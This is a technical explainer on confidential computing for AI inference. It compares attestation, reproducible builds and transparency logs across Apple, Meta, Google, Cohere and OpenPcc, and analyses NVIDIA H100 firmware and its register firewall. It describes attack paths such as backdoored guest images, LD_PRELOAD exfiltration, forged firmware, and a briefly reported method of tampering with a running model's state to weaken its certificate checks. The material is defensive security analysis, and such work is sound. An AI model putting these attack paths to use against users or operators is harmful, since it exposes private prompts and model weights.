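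Pattern Labs and Anthropic's remedy is an open audit of the program's source code, which can take two forms. With shared source, the model owner and the operator can read the code, but the data owner can't. With open source, all three can. The model owner should lose little by opening the source, because the program is a generic loader and anyone could reverse-engineer a secret in it anyway.

How much there is to audit depends on where the designer draws the boundary. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the whole inference engine runs inside the confidential VM. The engine could be vLLM, which is open source and widely used, or the model provider's own server. Anthropic's design leaves most of the inference server outside the boundary, where it changes often and handles only ciphertext. The loader appears to that server as an accelerator and runs any program signed by Anthropic's build server.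 The build server should sign a program only after several engineers have reviewed it. An outsider who audited only the loader would not have seen those programs and would still be trusting the build server and the reviewers.

Audits also go out of date. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* notes that changing the kernel, a driver or the inference server produces new measurements, which someone must approve before the key manager will release production keys again. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026), the base VM image gets a new release every week. Few outside auditors could keep up with weekly releases by reading the code.

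NVIDIA's position is that most parties can rely on signed and measured software without reading each other's source. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, explains that if a program is closed, the customer can't work out its expected hash and has to take the reference value from the developer. A matching report then confirms only that a program with that hash is running, and that program could contain a backdoor. So the measurement protects the customer well against an operator who swaps the program, but not against the developer who wrote it.

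### From source code to binary

Auditing the source code is not enough, because the processor runs and measures the compiled binary. Whoever controls the build can add a few lines that send prompts elsewhere without changing the published source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that even without an attacker, if either the model owner or the operator builds the program, the other two parties lose their assurance.

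Build machines are also attractive targets. The white paper cites a 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference, which showed that build tools for SGX, an older Intel TEE, arrived over an unencrypted connection. Someone on the network could have inserted malware into the tools, and through them into the protected program.

The strongest remedy is a reproducible build. One party compiles the program and publishes the result, the others compile the same source, and everyone compares hashes. According to *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026), a checker needs the full set of build tools, a deterministic environment, and about as much computing power as the original build. A typical build also has three stages (compiling the program, making a container image, and packaging the image for the TEE), and each must produce identical output every time.

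*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes how easily build reproducibility fails. Compilers insert timestamps, linkers record file paths, and parallel builds produce outputs in varying order. A single nondeterministic component anywhere among the dependencies can make the whole build unreproducible. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress towards reproducible VM images for WhatsApp, but that full reproducibility was still a challenge.

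Where a build isn't reproducible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest comparing the binary with the source using analysis tools such as BinDiff. An analyst then has to judge whether each difference is harmless. Alternatively, the parties can use a binary from an open-source project or other third party that publishes its own evidence, if that evidence is sound.

Arko and Asad's tool, Kettle, runs the compiler in a confidential VM. The VM records the source version, the dependencies, the tools and the hash of the output, and the processor signs a report that commits to this record. A customer checks one signature and a few hashes instead of repeating the build. Customers also need a way to verify Kettle itself, so Arko and Asad made Kettle and its VM image reproducible. This confines the hard work of making builds reproducible to one program. The remaining weakness is that the build evidence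 and the running service both depend on AMD's or Intel's hardware, so an attacker who can forge attestation reports could fake the evidence for both. Arko and Asad also note that a record of where a binary came from does not show that the source is safe.

Imamura tries to fill that last gap for code that the developer wants to keep secret. An open-source auditing program runs in a TEE, examines the secret source, and issues a signed certificate that links the source's hash to the verdict. A second certificate, from a build in a TEE, links the same source to the binary. The prototype covers only the audit, and it ran a syntax check and a simple security scanner on Python scripts, which is much simpler than auditing an inference engine. A developer could also run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises customers to say in advance which audits they require. Libraries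 that the program loads at run time need separate checks.

### Leaks with the hardware intact

Even an honestly built program can leak secrets if it has a bug. The Linux kernel, the Python interpreter and machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch all run inside the TEE with the secrets, and a flaw in any of them may be enough to expose those secrets. The host is well placed to exploit such a flaw. For example, when the guest looks up a network address, the host can pose as the server and send a malformed reply that triggers a bug in the code that reads it.

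Designers reduce the software that must be trusted by leaving unneeded components out of the guest. NVIDIA's guest image should contain the inference server, the attestation client, the GPU libraries and a few start-up and health-check components, with remote login disabled. Meta removed unneeded dependencies from vLLM. It also loads models only in a weights-only format, because Python's older "pickle" files can run code when opened.

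One of the WhatsApp findings was that the VM read a configuration file after the hardware had measured the VM. A malicious insider at Meta could have used the file to set LD_PRELOAD, a Linux variable that makes a program load an extra library when it starts. That library could have copied every message to another server, and attestation would still have passed. Meta now rejects this variable and restricts the characters allowed in other variables. A second review, by the security consultancy NCC Group, found unnecessary network interfaces in the VMs. According to Heise's *Writing Help*, a compromised host could have used them to take data out.

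Logs are harder to leave out because engineers can't log in to a confidential VM and depend on what it reports. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* recommends that logging of prompts and answers be off by default. The model provider controls which events the software emits, and the platform operator controls whether anyone collects them, so a data owner who wants no trace of a prompt relies on both.

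Meta's system exports a text log message only if it matches a list of approved patterns. The filter is part of the measured image, so Meta can't secretly loosen it. Logs leave unfiltered during start-up, but that phase ends before any user connects and the VM can't return to it. Crash reports omit any part of the program's call history that the software can't identify, because after a memory error those entries may contain fragments of user data. The weak point is human judgment, because each team has to review its own log messages and decide which ones can never contain a user's words.

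Some data leaves Meta's TEE by design. When a question needs current information, the model in the TEE can write a web search query and send it in plaintext to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. Meta limits queries to 100 characters and five per prompt, strips the user's identity, and lets users turn the feature off. The model still determines what goes into the query, so users also have to trust the model's behaviour.

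### The supplier of the guest image

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out who is trusted for what when a company runs another firm's proprietary model on its own servers. The main roles are these:

| Role | Trusted for | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Defining the approved workload and protecting the model | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and operational logs |
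| Platform operator | Availability and correct launch | Plaintext weights, model keys and decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Correct implementation, measurements and patches | Production model keys, unless it also runs key release |
| Application developer | Application behaviour, authorization and logging | Plaintext weights and model keys |
| Key-release authority | Enforcing and auditing the policy | Administration of the host or VM, by default |

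The first row does not show a risk from the model provider. The provider may not see the customer's stored data or logs, but it builds the guest image, which reads every prompt. It also defines which measurements count as approved. If it put a backdoor in the image, it would register that image's hash as the correct one. The VM would then pass attestation, receive the key and start serving, with every check in the key-release procedure working as designed.

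NVIDIA acknowledges this. The threats it lists as outside the design's protection include a malicious guest image from the model provider and a compromised key-release administrator, like the one in the AWS example. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, lists the same exceptions.

They are easier to accept in the setting the guide covers, where the customer controls the network around the server. A backdoored image that collected prompts would still have to get them past the customer's gateway. Someone who uses a hosted assistant has no gateway in front of the VM. If the model owner also runs the service, that user's protection against the model owner depends on whether an independent party can examine the image and match it to the one running.

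## The case for trusting only what outsiders can inspect

A rule stricter than the chip makers' or the system designers' would allow a component into the TCB only if people outside the company can examine it and confirm that the same version is running. The user still has to trust the component, but outsiders have had a chance to look for a backdoor, and the company can't later replace it without being noticed.

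Apple was the first to build a large service around this rule. Its Private Cloud Compute (PCC), launched in 2024, handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the service, covers accidents as much as attacks. A new release might add a line of logging that captures user data. A load balancer might record thousands of requests while engineers troubleshoot it. An administrator who backs up a live server during an outage might copy users' prompts. A provider that sincerely promised not to keep data could break its promise in any of these ways without outsiders knowing.

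### Apple's requirements

The first of Apple's five requirements for PCC is stateless computation, meaning that a server may use personal data only to answer the request and must keep none of it after responding. The inference process deletes each request's data when it finishes, and the server periodically recycles the memory spaces that held it. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on Apple's chips, generates new random disk keys at every reboot and never stores them, so any data left on the disk is unreadable after a restart.

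The second requirement is that technical means enforce the guarantees, so PCC can't depend on components whose behaviour is hard to constrain. The user's device encrypts each request directly to the keys of particular servers. Load balancers and gateways never get the keys needed to decrypt it, so what they log matters much less.

Third, Apple's staff must have no privileged access while the system runs. The servers have no remote shell, debugger, or general-purpose log, and they run only code that Apple signed in advance. Even during an outage, engineers see only a fixed set of metrics that Apple reviewed beforehand.

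The fourth, non-targetability, concedes that the hardware may fail. Apple assumes that a sophisticated attacker with physical access might extract data from a server, and tries to stop that attacker from choosing whose data it is. Several measures work together:

- The request carries no identity, only a single-use credential based on a blind signature. The issuer signs the credential without seeing it, so it can later recognise a valid one but can't tell whom it was for.
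- A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address.
- The device encrypts the request for a small subset of servers, and the load balancer that proposes the subset doesn't know who is asking.

An attacker who has broken into one server therefore gets a small, random share of the traffic. To use a particular person's internet address to direct their requests to that server, the attacker would have to compromise both the relay and the load balancer.

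The last requirement is verifiable transparency, which lets outsiders check the other four. It depends on a transparency log, a public list to which the company can add entries but from which it can't remove them undetected. Apple's works like this:

1. Apple records the measurements of each production release in the log.
2. A server attests to the software it is running.
3. The user's device looks for a matching release in the log, and releases the key to its request only if it finds one.
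4. Apple publishes the software images within 90 days, and researchers compare them with the logged measurements.

Suppose Apple, or someone who had taken over its build system, wanted to read one customer's prompts. They could build an image that copies prompts, but it would have a new measurement, and devices would not send prompts to a server running it until that measurement was in the log. The log entry would be permanent, and Apple would have to publish the image or explain why it was missing. The non-targetability measures would also make it hard to route that customer to the altered server.

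Devices can start sending data to a release up to 90 days before outsiders can examine it. During that period, the log only prevents Apple from later denying what it ran. Researchers get compiled software and only part of the source code, so they have to reverse-engineer much of the software and can't rebuild it to check. Apple helps them by providing a virtual version of a server that runs on a Mac. It also publishes the boot loader and the Secure Enclave's firmware unencrypted, which it had not done for any earlier platform.

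### PCC on other companies' chips

For its first two years PCC ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026 Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the most demanding requests would also run in Google Cloud on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors with TDX. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes this as an expansion, since Apple's own servers continue in parallel. The five requirements are unchanged, but Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview period.

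Apple rejects the chip makers' threat model for this version because it doubts that the processor's isolation is enough against side channels and other attacks from outside the confidential VM. It therefore counts the firmware and the host's software as part of the TCB too, and requires them to meet the same transparency rules. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Google and Apple built an open-source host stack so that outsiders could inspect it. Including the firmware and host software makes the TCB larger, which designers normally try to avoid, but an attacker who wants to exploit a side channel from the host must first get unapproved code onto a host whose software Apple also checks.

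Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, generalized the argument at an industry conference that month. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that he ranked cloud AI services on four levels. Level 0 relies on policy. Level 1 adds auditable, isolated inference with measured boot, and level 2 adds public verification, anonymous sign-in and non-targetability. Level 3 also covers side channels and tampering in the hardware supply chain. The scale is Apple's own, and its top levels list properties that Apple designed PCC to have. Still, under this scale, a confidential VM with a GPU in confidential mode would not by itself satisfy those who trust only what outsiders can inspect.

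For PCC on Google Cloud, Apple promises to publish "all binaries" and includes firmware in the TCB, but did not specify whether researchers will get the NVIDIA GPU's firmware in readable form. If they don't, the system will contain a component that handles plaintext and that outsiders can't inspect, which PCC's own rule forbids. Apple plans to release a fuller security guide later in 2026.

### Services that followed

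Meta's Private Processing comes closest to Apple's design. Requests carry anonymous credentials and go through a relay run by Fastly, a content-delivery company. The WhatsApp app connects only if the server's software has a signed log entry. After a server is selected, some features send encrypted traffic directly to it, which can reveal the user's IP address to Meta. In those cases, Meta relies on selecting servers randomly and limiting retries.

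Meta releases its binaries only to "eligible researchers". Models and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) stay private. Their hashes go into the log, so Meta can't secretly give one user a different model, but outsiders can't examine the models or prompts themselves. Meta argues that these private items contain no executable code. They still influence what leaves the TEE, because the model writes the web search queries that go out in plaintext. Users can see the exact queries, so they can check this path afterward without access to the model.

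The log also differs from Apple's. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, signs each hash with a timestamp and a sequence number. Meta acknowledges that the log is a simple list, not a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all entries into one value so that anyone can detect a removed or altered entry. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), the full report of the Trail of Bits audit, lists the dependence on one honest party as a finding. Someone who stole Cloudflare's signing key could sign an entry for a malicious image and show it to the app without listing it publicly.

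Google publishes much less. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a Google service that runs Gemini models on the company's own TPUs, with AMD confidential VMs in front. Google puts the hashes of its server applications in a public ledger before they handle traffic, but doesn't publish the applications. Someone watching the ledger can therefore see that the software changed, but not how. For anything else, outsiders depend on an audit that Google commissioned from NCC Group.

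The user's device verifies only the front-end server. That server then verifies the next one, and so on to the TPUs, against reference values and a key store that are internal to Google. Google describes the TPU platform as "comparable to a typical TEE" and planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Google also planned to add server-side memory that carries over between a user's devices. The 2025 design discarded user data at the end of each session. Lasting memory would need a different guarantee, about who holds the key to the stored data, which would give outsiders more to check.

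On September 16, 2026, Cohere added an encrypted tier to Model Vault, its service that gives each customer a dedicated deployment. The tier runs on Intel or AMD confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs. According to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026), Cohere registers the approved measurements with Intel's attestation service, and customers can check reports against them with open-source tools. Cohere says that every inference returns a report, though Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens on each request or only when the VM starts. Customers can't yet confirm that the serving software doesn't log or leak data, but Cohere plans to release all of it so that auditors can check.

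The table compares what each service offers to outsiders. The fourth column lists firmware that each service depends on but its release does not cover.

| Service | Published software | Who can examine it | Firmware outside the release | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCC on Apple chips | All production images, some source code | Anyone | None named; boot loader and Secure Enclave firmware are public | Apple is both owner and operator |
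| PCC on Google Cloud | All binaries promised; open-source host software | Anyone; some researchers get live test servers | Unclear for NVIDIA and Intel | In the confidential VM and GPU; Apple's promises concern user data |
| Private Processing | Binaries, but no models or prompts | Eligible researchers | AMD, NVIDIA | Private, with hashes in the log |
| Private AI Compute | Hashes only | Auditors chosen by Google | AMD, Google's Titan and TPU | Google is both owner and operator |
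| Model Vault | None yet; serving software promised | Customers can check measurements | Intel or AMD, NVIDIA | In the confidential VM and GPU; Cohere's promises concern customer data |
| *OpenPcc* | Source code of a prototype | Anyone | Intel, NVIDIA | Prototype uses a public model |

These designs mainly protect the user. Apple, Meta and Google mostly run their own models on their own machines, so there is no separate operator to hide the weights from. With suitable key release, the same hardware would hide a model owner's weights from a cloud provider, as it presumably does for Cohere.

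### An open version on commodity hardware

*OpenPcc* (2026) aims to provide Apple's guarantees with hardware anyone can buy. Its designers compared six earlier systems and derived seven properties. Four concern software: end-to-end encryption, no retention of data, reproducible builds and user anonymity. The other three are remote attestation, non-proprietary hardware, and separation of trust, meaning that the company running the service must not also vouch for the hardware.

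In the prototype, Intel's attestation service verifies both the Intel processor and the NVIDIA GPU. To bind the server's public key to the attestation token, the service hashes the key with a fresh random number and includes the hash in the token it signs. The client recomputes the hash, so it needs no certificate from the service provider.

If *N* requests share a token, each request's share of the two seconds it takes to produce is about 2,032/*N* milliseconds, and the client's checks add 1.5 milliseconds per request. At the measured speed of 88 text tokens per second, one stream of 128-token answers completes about 206 requests in the five minutes before the shared token expires, so the total overhead is about 11 milliseconds per request.

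Encryption and attestation slowed the service less than an ordinary gateway did. With 64 simultaneous requests and prompts of 1,024 tokens, the unprotected model generated 63 tokens per second in each stream when the researchers ran it directly, but only 26 behind the gateway. Any hosted service needs some such layer, so the researchers reasonably exclude its slowdown from the overhead of confidentiality.

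*OpenPcc* claims to fully satisfy all seven properties, but its section on future work says the prototype has no relay, no reproducible image and no transparency log. Users therefore reveal their internet address to the gateway, and outsiders can read the source but can't match it to a running server. The client also accepts processors that Intel's service reports as out of date, which could include machines without the latest security fixes. The measurements show that the cryptography adds an acceptable overhead, but nobody has yet shown that a small team can run the whole scheme, and *OpenPcc* describes reproducible images at production scale as an unsolved problem.

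### Logged software with bugs in it

A transparency log makes secret changes detectable, but a device that checks the log can't distinguish a release with a serious bug from a sound one, because both have valid entries. In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) disclosed a flaw in PCC that Sentry's founder, Drinor Selmanaj, had found. It was a path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. According to *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026), the flaw allowed an attacker to write files with full system privileges and redirect the service's telemetry. Apple's bounty programme exists so that outsiders will find and report such flaws, as Selmanaj did.

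Trail of Bits found a similar problem in its WhatsApp audit. The host gives the VM tables that describe the available hardware, and Meta's measurement did not cover them. A malicious host could have used the tables to invent a device with access to the VM's memory, and attestation would still have passed. Meta fixed this by having the boot loader check the tables.

Checking the log is itself a program that can have bugs. Hess and colleagues found three in Meta's:

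- The app didn't check which log an entry came from. A malicious engineer could have registered a doctored image in a test log that nobody monitored.
- Entries never expired. If researchers exposed a hole in an old image, an insider could redeploy it, and the app would accept it because it was still in the log.
- When a model file failed its log check inside the VM, the service printed an error and started anyway.

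Meta fixed all three. The second can affect any permanent log, because vulnerable releases stay listed. Meta's entries for VM images now expire after some weeks, and the company publishes a list of revoked software every three hours. Users are exposed from when a flaw is discovered until the software is revoked, so the benefit of inspection depends on how many capable people look and how quickly the company responds.

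### One company in every role

Apple designs the chip in its own servers, runs the data centre, signs the software and issues the certificate that identifies a genuine server. It also wrote the phone software that checks all this. *OpenPcc* argues that the guarantees are questionable because the operator and the root of trust are the same party.

The objection is sound because Apple could in principle issue a certificate to a fake server that reports a logged measurement while running something else. Every check would pass, and nothing unusual would appear in the log. Apple's safeguards against this are procedural. Several of its teams cross-check each server before it enters service, and an observer from outside the company monitors the process. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that provisions the servers. These measures would make a fake server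 harder to conceal, but a user can't verify them from a phone.

Buying chips from others changes the risk without clearly reducing it. To forge an attestation report, Meta would need AMD's help or a stolen key, which makes deliberate cheating harder. Meta's threat model excludes collusion with its hardware suppliers. But accidents become more likely, because a serious flaw at either AMD or NVIDIA could expose the prompts. Apple uses its own chips, so there is only one supplier to audit and hold responsible.

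For Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud, Apple requires attestation of any component that could leak user data if compromised to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple also keeps its own permanent ledger of every machine in the fleet. InfoQ concludes that compromising a single vendor would not break the chain of verification. That is true for forged attestation reports, but a second root of trust wouldn't help if the GPU's memory protection were flawed, because the GPU holds the plaintext however many vendors sign the report. Devices also still accept only software that Apple has approved, so a user who distrusts Apple gains little.

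### Whether secrecy protects firmware

Defenders of closed firmware reply that publishing it would help attackers. NVIDIA encrypted the T4's firmware for this reason. The argument has some merit, since an attacker with the auditors' access to Meta's source could have found many of the same flaws. Publication can also expose a flaw before other companies have patched it, so Meta may withhold an image for about 90 days, sometimes longer, when it contains a fix that a supplier has not yet announced.

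But that is only an argument for delaying publication, which the services that publish their software already allow. Hess and colleagues recommend that Meta commit to a maximum delay and have an independent reviewer examine any release it must hold back for longer. A chip maker could do the same with firmware.

Secrecy is also weakest against the attackers whom confidential computing is meant to stop. An operator owns the hardware, can study it for years and may be able to pay for expert help. Independent researchers, who would report what they found, usually have less hardware, time and help. Even Meta's hired auditors did not review AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware. And if a supplier's own employee plants a backdoor, secrecy only helps to hide it. Apple gave up secrecy for its boot loader and Secure Enclave firmware in PCC, where a flaw could expose many users at once. Its decision shows that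 a chip designer with a great deal to lose judged the risk acceptable, though it doesn't prove that openness is safer.

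## GPU firmware as trusted code

An H100's confidentiality depends on its firmware, which outsiders know less about than almost any other part of the TCB. In ordinary mode, the host can read the GPU's memory. Each time the GPU starts in confidential mode, firmware on its small controllers must wipe the memory, close the firewall, agree on keys with the VM and sign the evidence that it did so.

NVIDIA includes the GPU firmware in the TCB because no higher layer could make up for a failure in it. Even if a user encrypts a prompt correctly, the model owner writes a strict key release policy, and auditors rebuild the VM image bit for bit, the prompt and the weights still end up in plaintext in GPU memory, behind a firewall that the firmware sets up. The firmware also holds the GPU's copy of the keys that protect data entering and leaving the GPU.

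Bad firmware could also change what a model does. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports on research by the security firm Eclypsium into how an attacker could alter a running model from the layers underneath it. In one of the firm's examples, a small change to a coding model's running state pushes it towards weaker certificate checks. Garland (2026), in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, reports that NVIDIA took part in the demonstration. Geller describes the host machine's operating system, kernel and drivers as the easiest target. A confidential VM removes the host's software as a target, but the GPU's firmware remains one.

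### The controllers and their duties

The relevant controllers on the H100 are the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and SEC2, three small processors on the same chip as the arithmetic units. Much of the public knowledge about them comes from Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University, who could not observe the controllers directly because the firmware is closed. Instead, the researchers added logging to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, ran the closed parts with modified libraries, recorded which controller each call went to, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They therefore have good evidence of what crosses the chip's boundary, but their account of what happens inside is mostly inference.

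The FSP boots first, then waits for the driver to send it the GSP's firmware. It checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before the GSP may run any of it.

The GSP then manages the GPU, initialising the chip and allocating its resources, work that the driver on the CPU would otherwise do. It communicates only with NVIDIA's kernel driver, which in confidential mode runs inside the VM. The GSP negotiates keys for the GPU, so it handles the master secret from which all the session keys are derived. It also accepts many types of command. Gu and colleagues found encodings for 1,588 of them in NVIDIA's development kit.

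SEC2 specialises in confidential mode. According to the patents, it marks out the compute protected region, switches the GPU into confidential mode, signs attestation reports and wipes memory that a program has freed. It also verifies the first signed instructions that set up the encrypted command channels. Unlike the GSP, it takes work from application-level software as well as from the kernel driver. SEC2 can decrypt and verify but cannot encrypt, so the signal it sends when it finishes wiping memory is unprotected. Gu and colleagues could not find a reason for this and suggest that NVIDIA explain it.

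The copy engines move data and have their own encryption hardware. In confidential mode, they encrypt whatever leaves the protected region and decrypt and check whatever enters it. Together with the GPU's memory management unit, they also confine the compute engines, which do the model's arithmetic. Under a rule NVIDIA first used for film frames, once a compute engine has touched protected memory, any attempt it makes to reach memory outside the region causes a fault.

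### Where the public accounts conflict

Whether the FSP or SEC2 handles attestation is one of several points on which sources disagree. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), the conference talk behind one side of that dispute, has slides showing an H100 with an FSP and no SEC2. An answer in a 2024 thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, about how SEC2 relates to the chip's root of trust, places both the FSP and SEC2 on the chip and gives part of the job to a third component.

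| Duty | Conflicting accounts |
|---|---|
| Switching on confidential mode | The FSP, in the 2023 talk; SEC2, in NVIDIA's patents |
| Reporting measurements | The FSP, in the talk; SEC2, in the patents; the external root-of-trust chip, where fitted, in the forum answer |
| Holding the GPU's identity | Gu and colleagues write that only SEC2 can access the fused identity key, but also that the identity certificate belongs to the GSP's boot ROM |
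| Starting the GSP on Blackwell | The FSP, in the Linux kernel's documentation; SEC2 as an additional route, in Gu and colleagues' reading of NVIDIA's driver |

Sources expand some of the abbreviations differently. The GSP's first-stage code is called FMC, which Gu and colleagues expand as "First Mutable Code". The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* expands it as "Falcon Microcontroller", after an older family of NVIDIA controllers. The first reading fits better, because FMC is code and the forum answer describes the H100's controllers as RISC-V designs. Hubbard's 2026 patch for nova-core, a Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs, expands FSP as "Firmware System Processor".

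NVIDIA probably moved duties from one controller to another between generations, and its documents describe different stages of the move. The same talk's diagram of the older A100 does show a SEC2. Another nova-core patch (Hubbard, 2026) separates the boot routes the same way, with Hopper and Blackwell starting through the FSP and older chips through SEC2. The patch is strong evidence about booting, because a driver that followed the wrong route would not start the GPU, but it doesn't establish which controller signs attestation reports.

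Anyone assessing a newly disclosed bug needs to know which controller does what. For example, a flaw in SEC2 is much more serious if SEC2 can access the identity key than if it only wipes memory. Gu and colleagues are right that a user who trusts the whole chip does not need this detail.

### From power-on to a working GPU

Secure boot is a chain in which each piece of code checks the signature on the next piece before running it. The first link has to be something that an attacker can't replace. On an H100 the chain runs roughly as follows:

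1. On boards that have an external root-of-trust chip, Microchip's CEC1736, that chip checks the FSP's firmware.
2. The FSP's boot ROM, permanent code in the silicon, checks the same firmware and starts it.
3. The driver in the VM unpacks two more images that NVIDIA ships with it: the FMC, and a larger program called the resource manager. It puts both in unprotected system memory and calculates how much GPU memory they will need.
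4. The driver sends the FSP a message with the FMC's address, hash, public key and signature.
5. The FSP copies the FMC, verifies the signature and lets it run.
6. The FMC reserves GPU memory, copies the resource manager into it, verifies that too, and starts it on the GSP.

SEC2 starts last. According to the forum answer, the GSP starts it, but this happens inside the chip and nobody outside NVIDIA has traced it. It is also unclear when the key negotiation happens, because Gu and colleagues place it before the launch of the resource manager in one passage and after it in another. If the earlier timing is correct, the small FMC may handle the master secret before the much larger resource manager is running.

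The chain used to depend more on the driver. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the driver on an Ampere GPU has to extract code from the VBIOS, manage SEC2 and the GSP, and take them through several stages. On Hopper, the driver sends one message to the FSP instead. This leaves less room for driver errors but makes the FSP's handling of that message critical.

Microchip makes the external chip, but NVIDIA (2026) explains in its guide to device attestation that the certificates on all its external roots of trust lead back to an NVIDIA root certificate, and that it supports no others. The chip's signature therefore does not provide an independent check on NVIDIA's claims about the GPU.

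### Firmware from memory the host can change

In steps 3 to 6, the VM sends the GPU's most sensitive code to it through memory that the hostile host can read and write. The VM has no better route at that point, because the GPU can't access the VM's private memory and they don't share keys yet. The host can therefore alter any byte of either image before the GPU fetches it.

A signature protects the firmware images from tampering. If the host changes one byte, the check fails and the GPU doesn't start. The customer then loses availability, which the threat model doesn't guarantee. The host gains little from reading the images, because they contain no customer secrets.

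According to Gu and colleagues, the FSP and the FMC each copy an image before verifying it, so they check the same code that will run. If the FSP instead verified its image in shared memory and then copied it, a malicious host could replace the image between the check and the copy. Outsiders can't confirm that the firmware always copies first, because the code is closed.

The signature also doesn't cover everything the firmware reads. The driver calculates the memory sizes at start-up and passes them to the firmware, so NVIDIA can't have signed them in advance. They presumably pass through shared memory too, since the GPU can't access the rest of the VM's memory. The FMC uses those sizes to reserve memory, and it has to treat them as hostile input because trusting an attacker-supplied length is a common cause of memory errors.

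The signature also does not prevent a rollback to an older image. Gu and colleagues point out that detecting outdated or revoked firmware requires attestation.

This arrangement divides responsibility for patches between whoever builds the VM image and the operator. The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, so the image builder can update it without touching the machine. The FSP boots before the driver loads, so its firmware must come from storage on the GPU board, as the VBIOS does, and the operator maintains that storage. A model owner with a current VM image may therefore still be running outdated FSP firmware if the operator is slow to update the board.

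### Three modes and a reset

The H100 has three operating modes, which Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe:

| Mode | Protections | Data paths in the driver | Performance counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | None | Ordinary | Available |
| On | Active | Confidential | Disabled |
| Devtools | None | Same as in On | Available |

Devtools mode lets programmers measure how their software performs on the confidential paths. A careless customer could mistake it for confidential mode, because the driver behaves the same way and the service works normally, but the GPU has no protection. If an operator chose devtools, by mistake or on purpose, the application would show few signs of it. The attestation report records the mode, so the customer has to check that field.

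The host chooses the GPU's confidential computing mode. The hypervisor or the server's management controller writes the setting to a small memory chip on the GPU board, and it takes effect at the next reset. Although the threat model treats the host as an attacker, letting it choose the mode is safe as long as the customer checks the GPU's attestation report before sending any secrets.

At every reset, the firmware wipes the GPU's memory, its internal state and all session keys, then configures the firewall, and only then enables the PCIe link. If it enabled the link first, the host could briefly read data left behind by the previous tenant. The firmware performs the wipe regardless of the GPU's mode before or after the reset.

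When the VM and its driver exit, the GPU locks itself until the next reset. It allows only one driver load per boot, so a service has to keep the driver loaded even when idle. If the driver crashes, the operator has to reset the GPU, and the service has to attest it and load the weights again. For a large model, this could cause a noticeable but safe outage.

### The register firewall

Software configures a chip through small control locations called registers. The host reaches the H100's registers over PCIe through a 16-megabyte window named BAR0. In ordinary mode, an administrator can use this window to read and change the GPU's settings. In confidential mode, a filter that NVIDIA calls the BAR0 decoupler hides most of the window, but a few registers have to stay accessible so that the host can still manage the GPU.

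NVIDIA doesn't publish a list of what stays open. Gu and colleagues therefore wrote a program that plays the hostile host and reads the whole window in steps of four bytes. That takes 4,194,304 reads. They ran it in both modes and sorted the answers:

| Answer | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

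The 99.78% figure slightly overstates the firewall's effect, because four-fifths of the window returned errors in ordinary mode too. It is fairer to count only the fields with readable values, and that count fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. This is still a 99.7% reduction, which is good evidence that the filter is on and works broadly as NVIDIA describes.

The scan can't show that the remaining fields are harmless. Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what most of them do, and one sensitive register could matter more than a thousand harmless ones. The researchers did identify one exposed field, a pointer that moves whenever the GPU logs a memory fault. They consider the risk low because faults are rare, but the pointer shows that the host can read traces of the tenant's activity.

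A zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the filter blocked the read, that no register exists at that address, or that the register contains zero. The program didn't test writes either. A register that hides its value might still accept a write, and a hostile host would want to change settings at least as much as read them. The scan covered one model of GPU with one VBIOS version after a normal start, so it doesn't show whether some unusual sequence of resets would leave the filter partly open. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to document the exposed registers and explain why the host needs them, which would take the company little effort.

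### What a bug in each component would expose

The damage depends on where the bug is. The cases below are hypothetical, worked out from the duties that the public sources describe.

A flaw in the FSP's boot ROM would be the hardest to repair, because the code is part of the silicon. NVIDIA could revoke or replace the affected GPUs but could not patch them. If the ROM accepted forged firmware, every later check would depend on the attacker's code. Boards with the Microchip chip would have a second check.

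Bugs in the FSP's updatable firmware are easier to fix but could do similar harm until they are patched. The FSP parses the driver's boot message, which the host may be able to alter in transit. If an overlong field in that message could overwrite the result of the signature check, the host could make the FSP start the host's own FMC, which would load a modified resource manager. The driver in the VM, though working correctly, would then negotiate keys with the compromised GSP, which would pass them to the host. Attestation would expose this only if the attacker's code couldn't influence the measurements, and we can't tell from the inconsistent public accounts whether it could.

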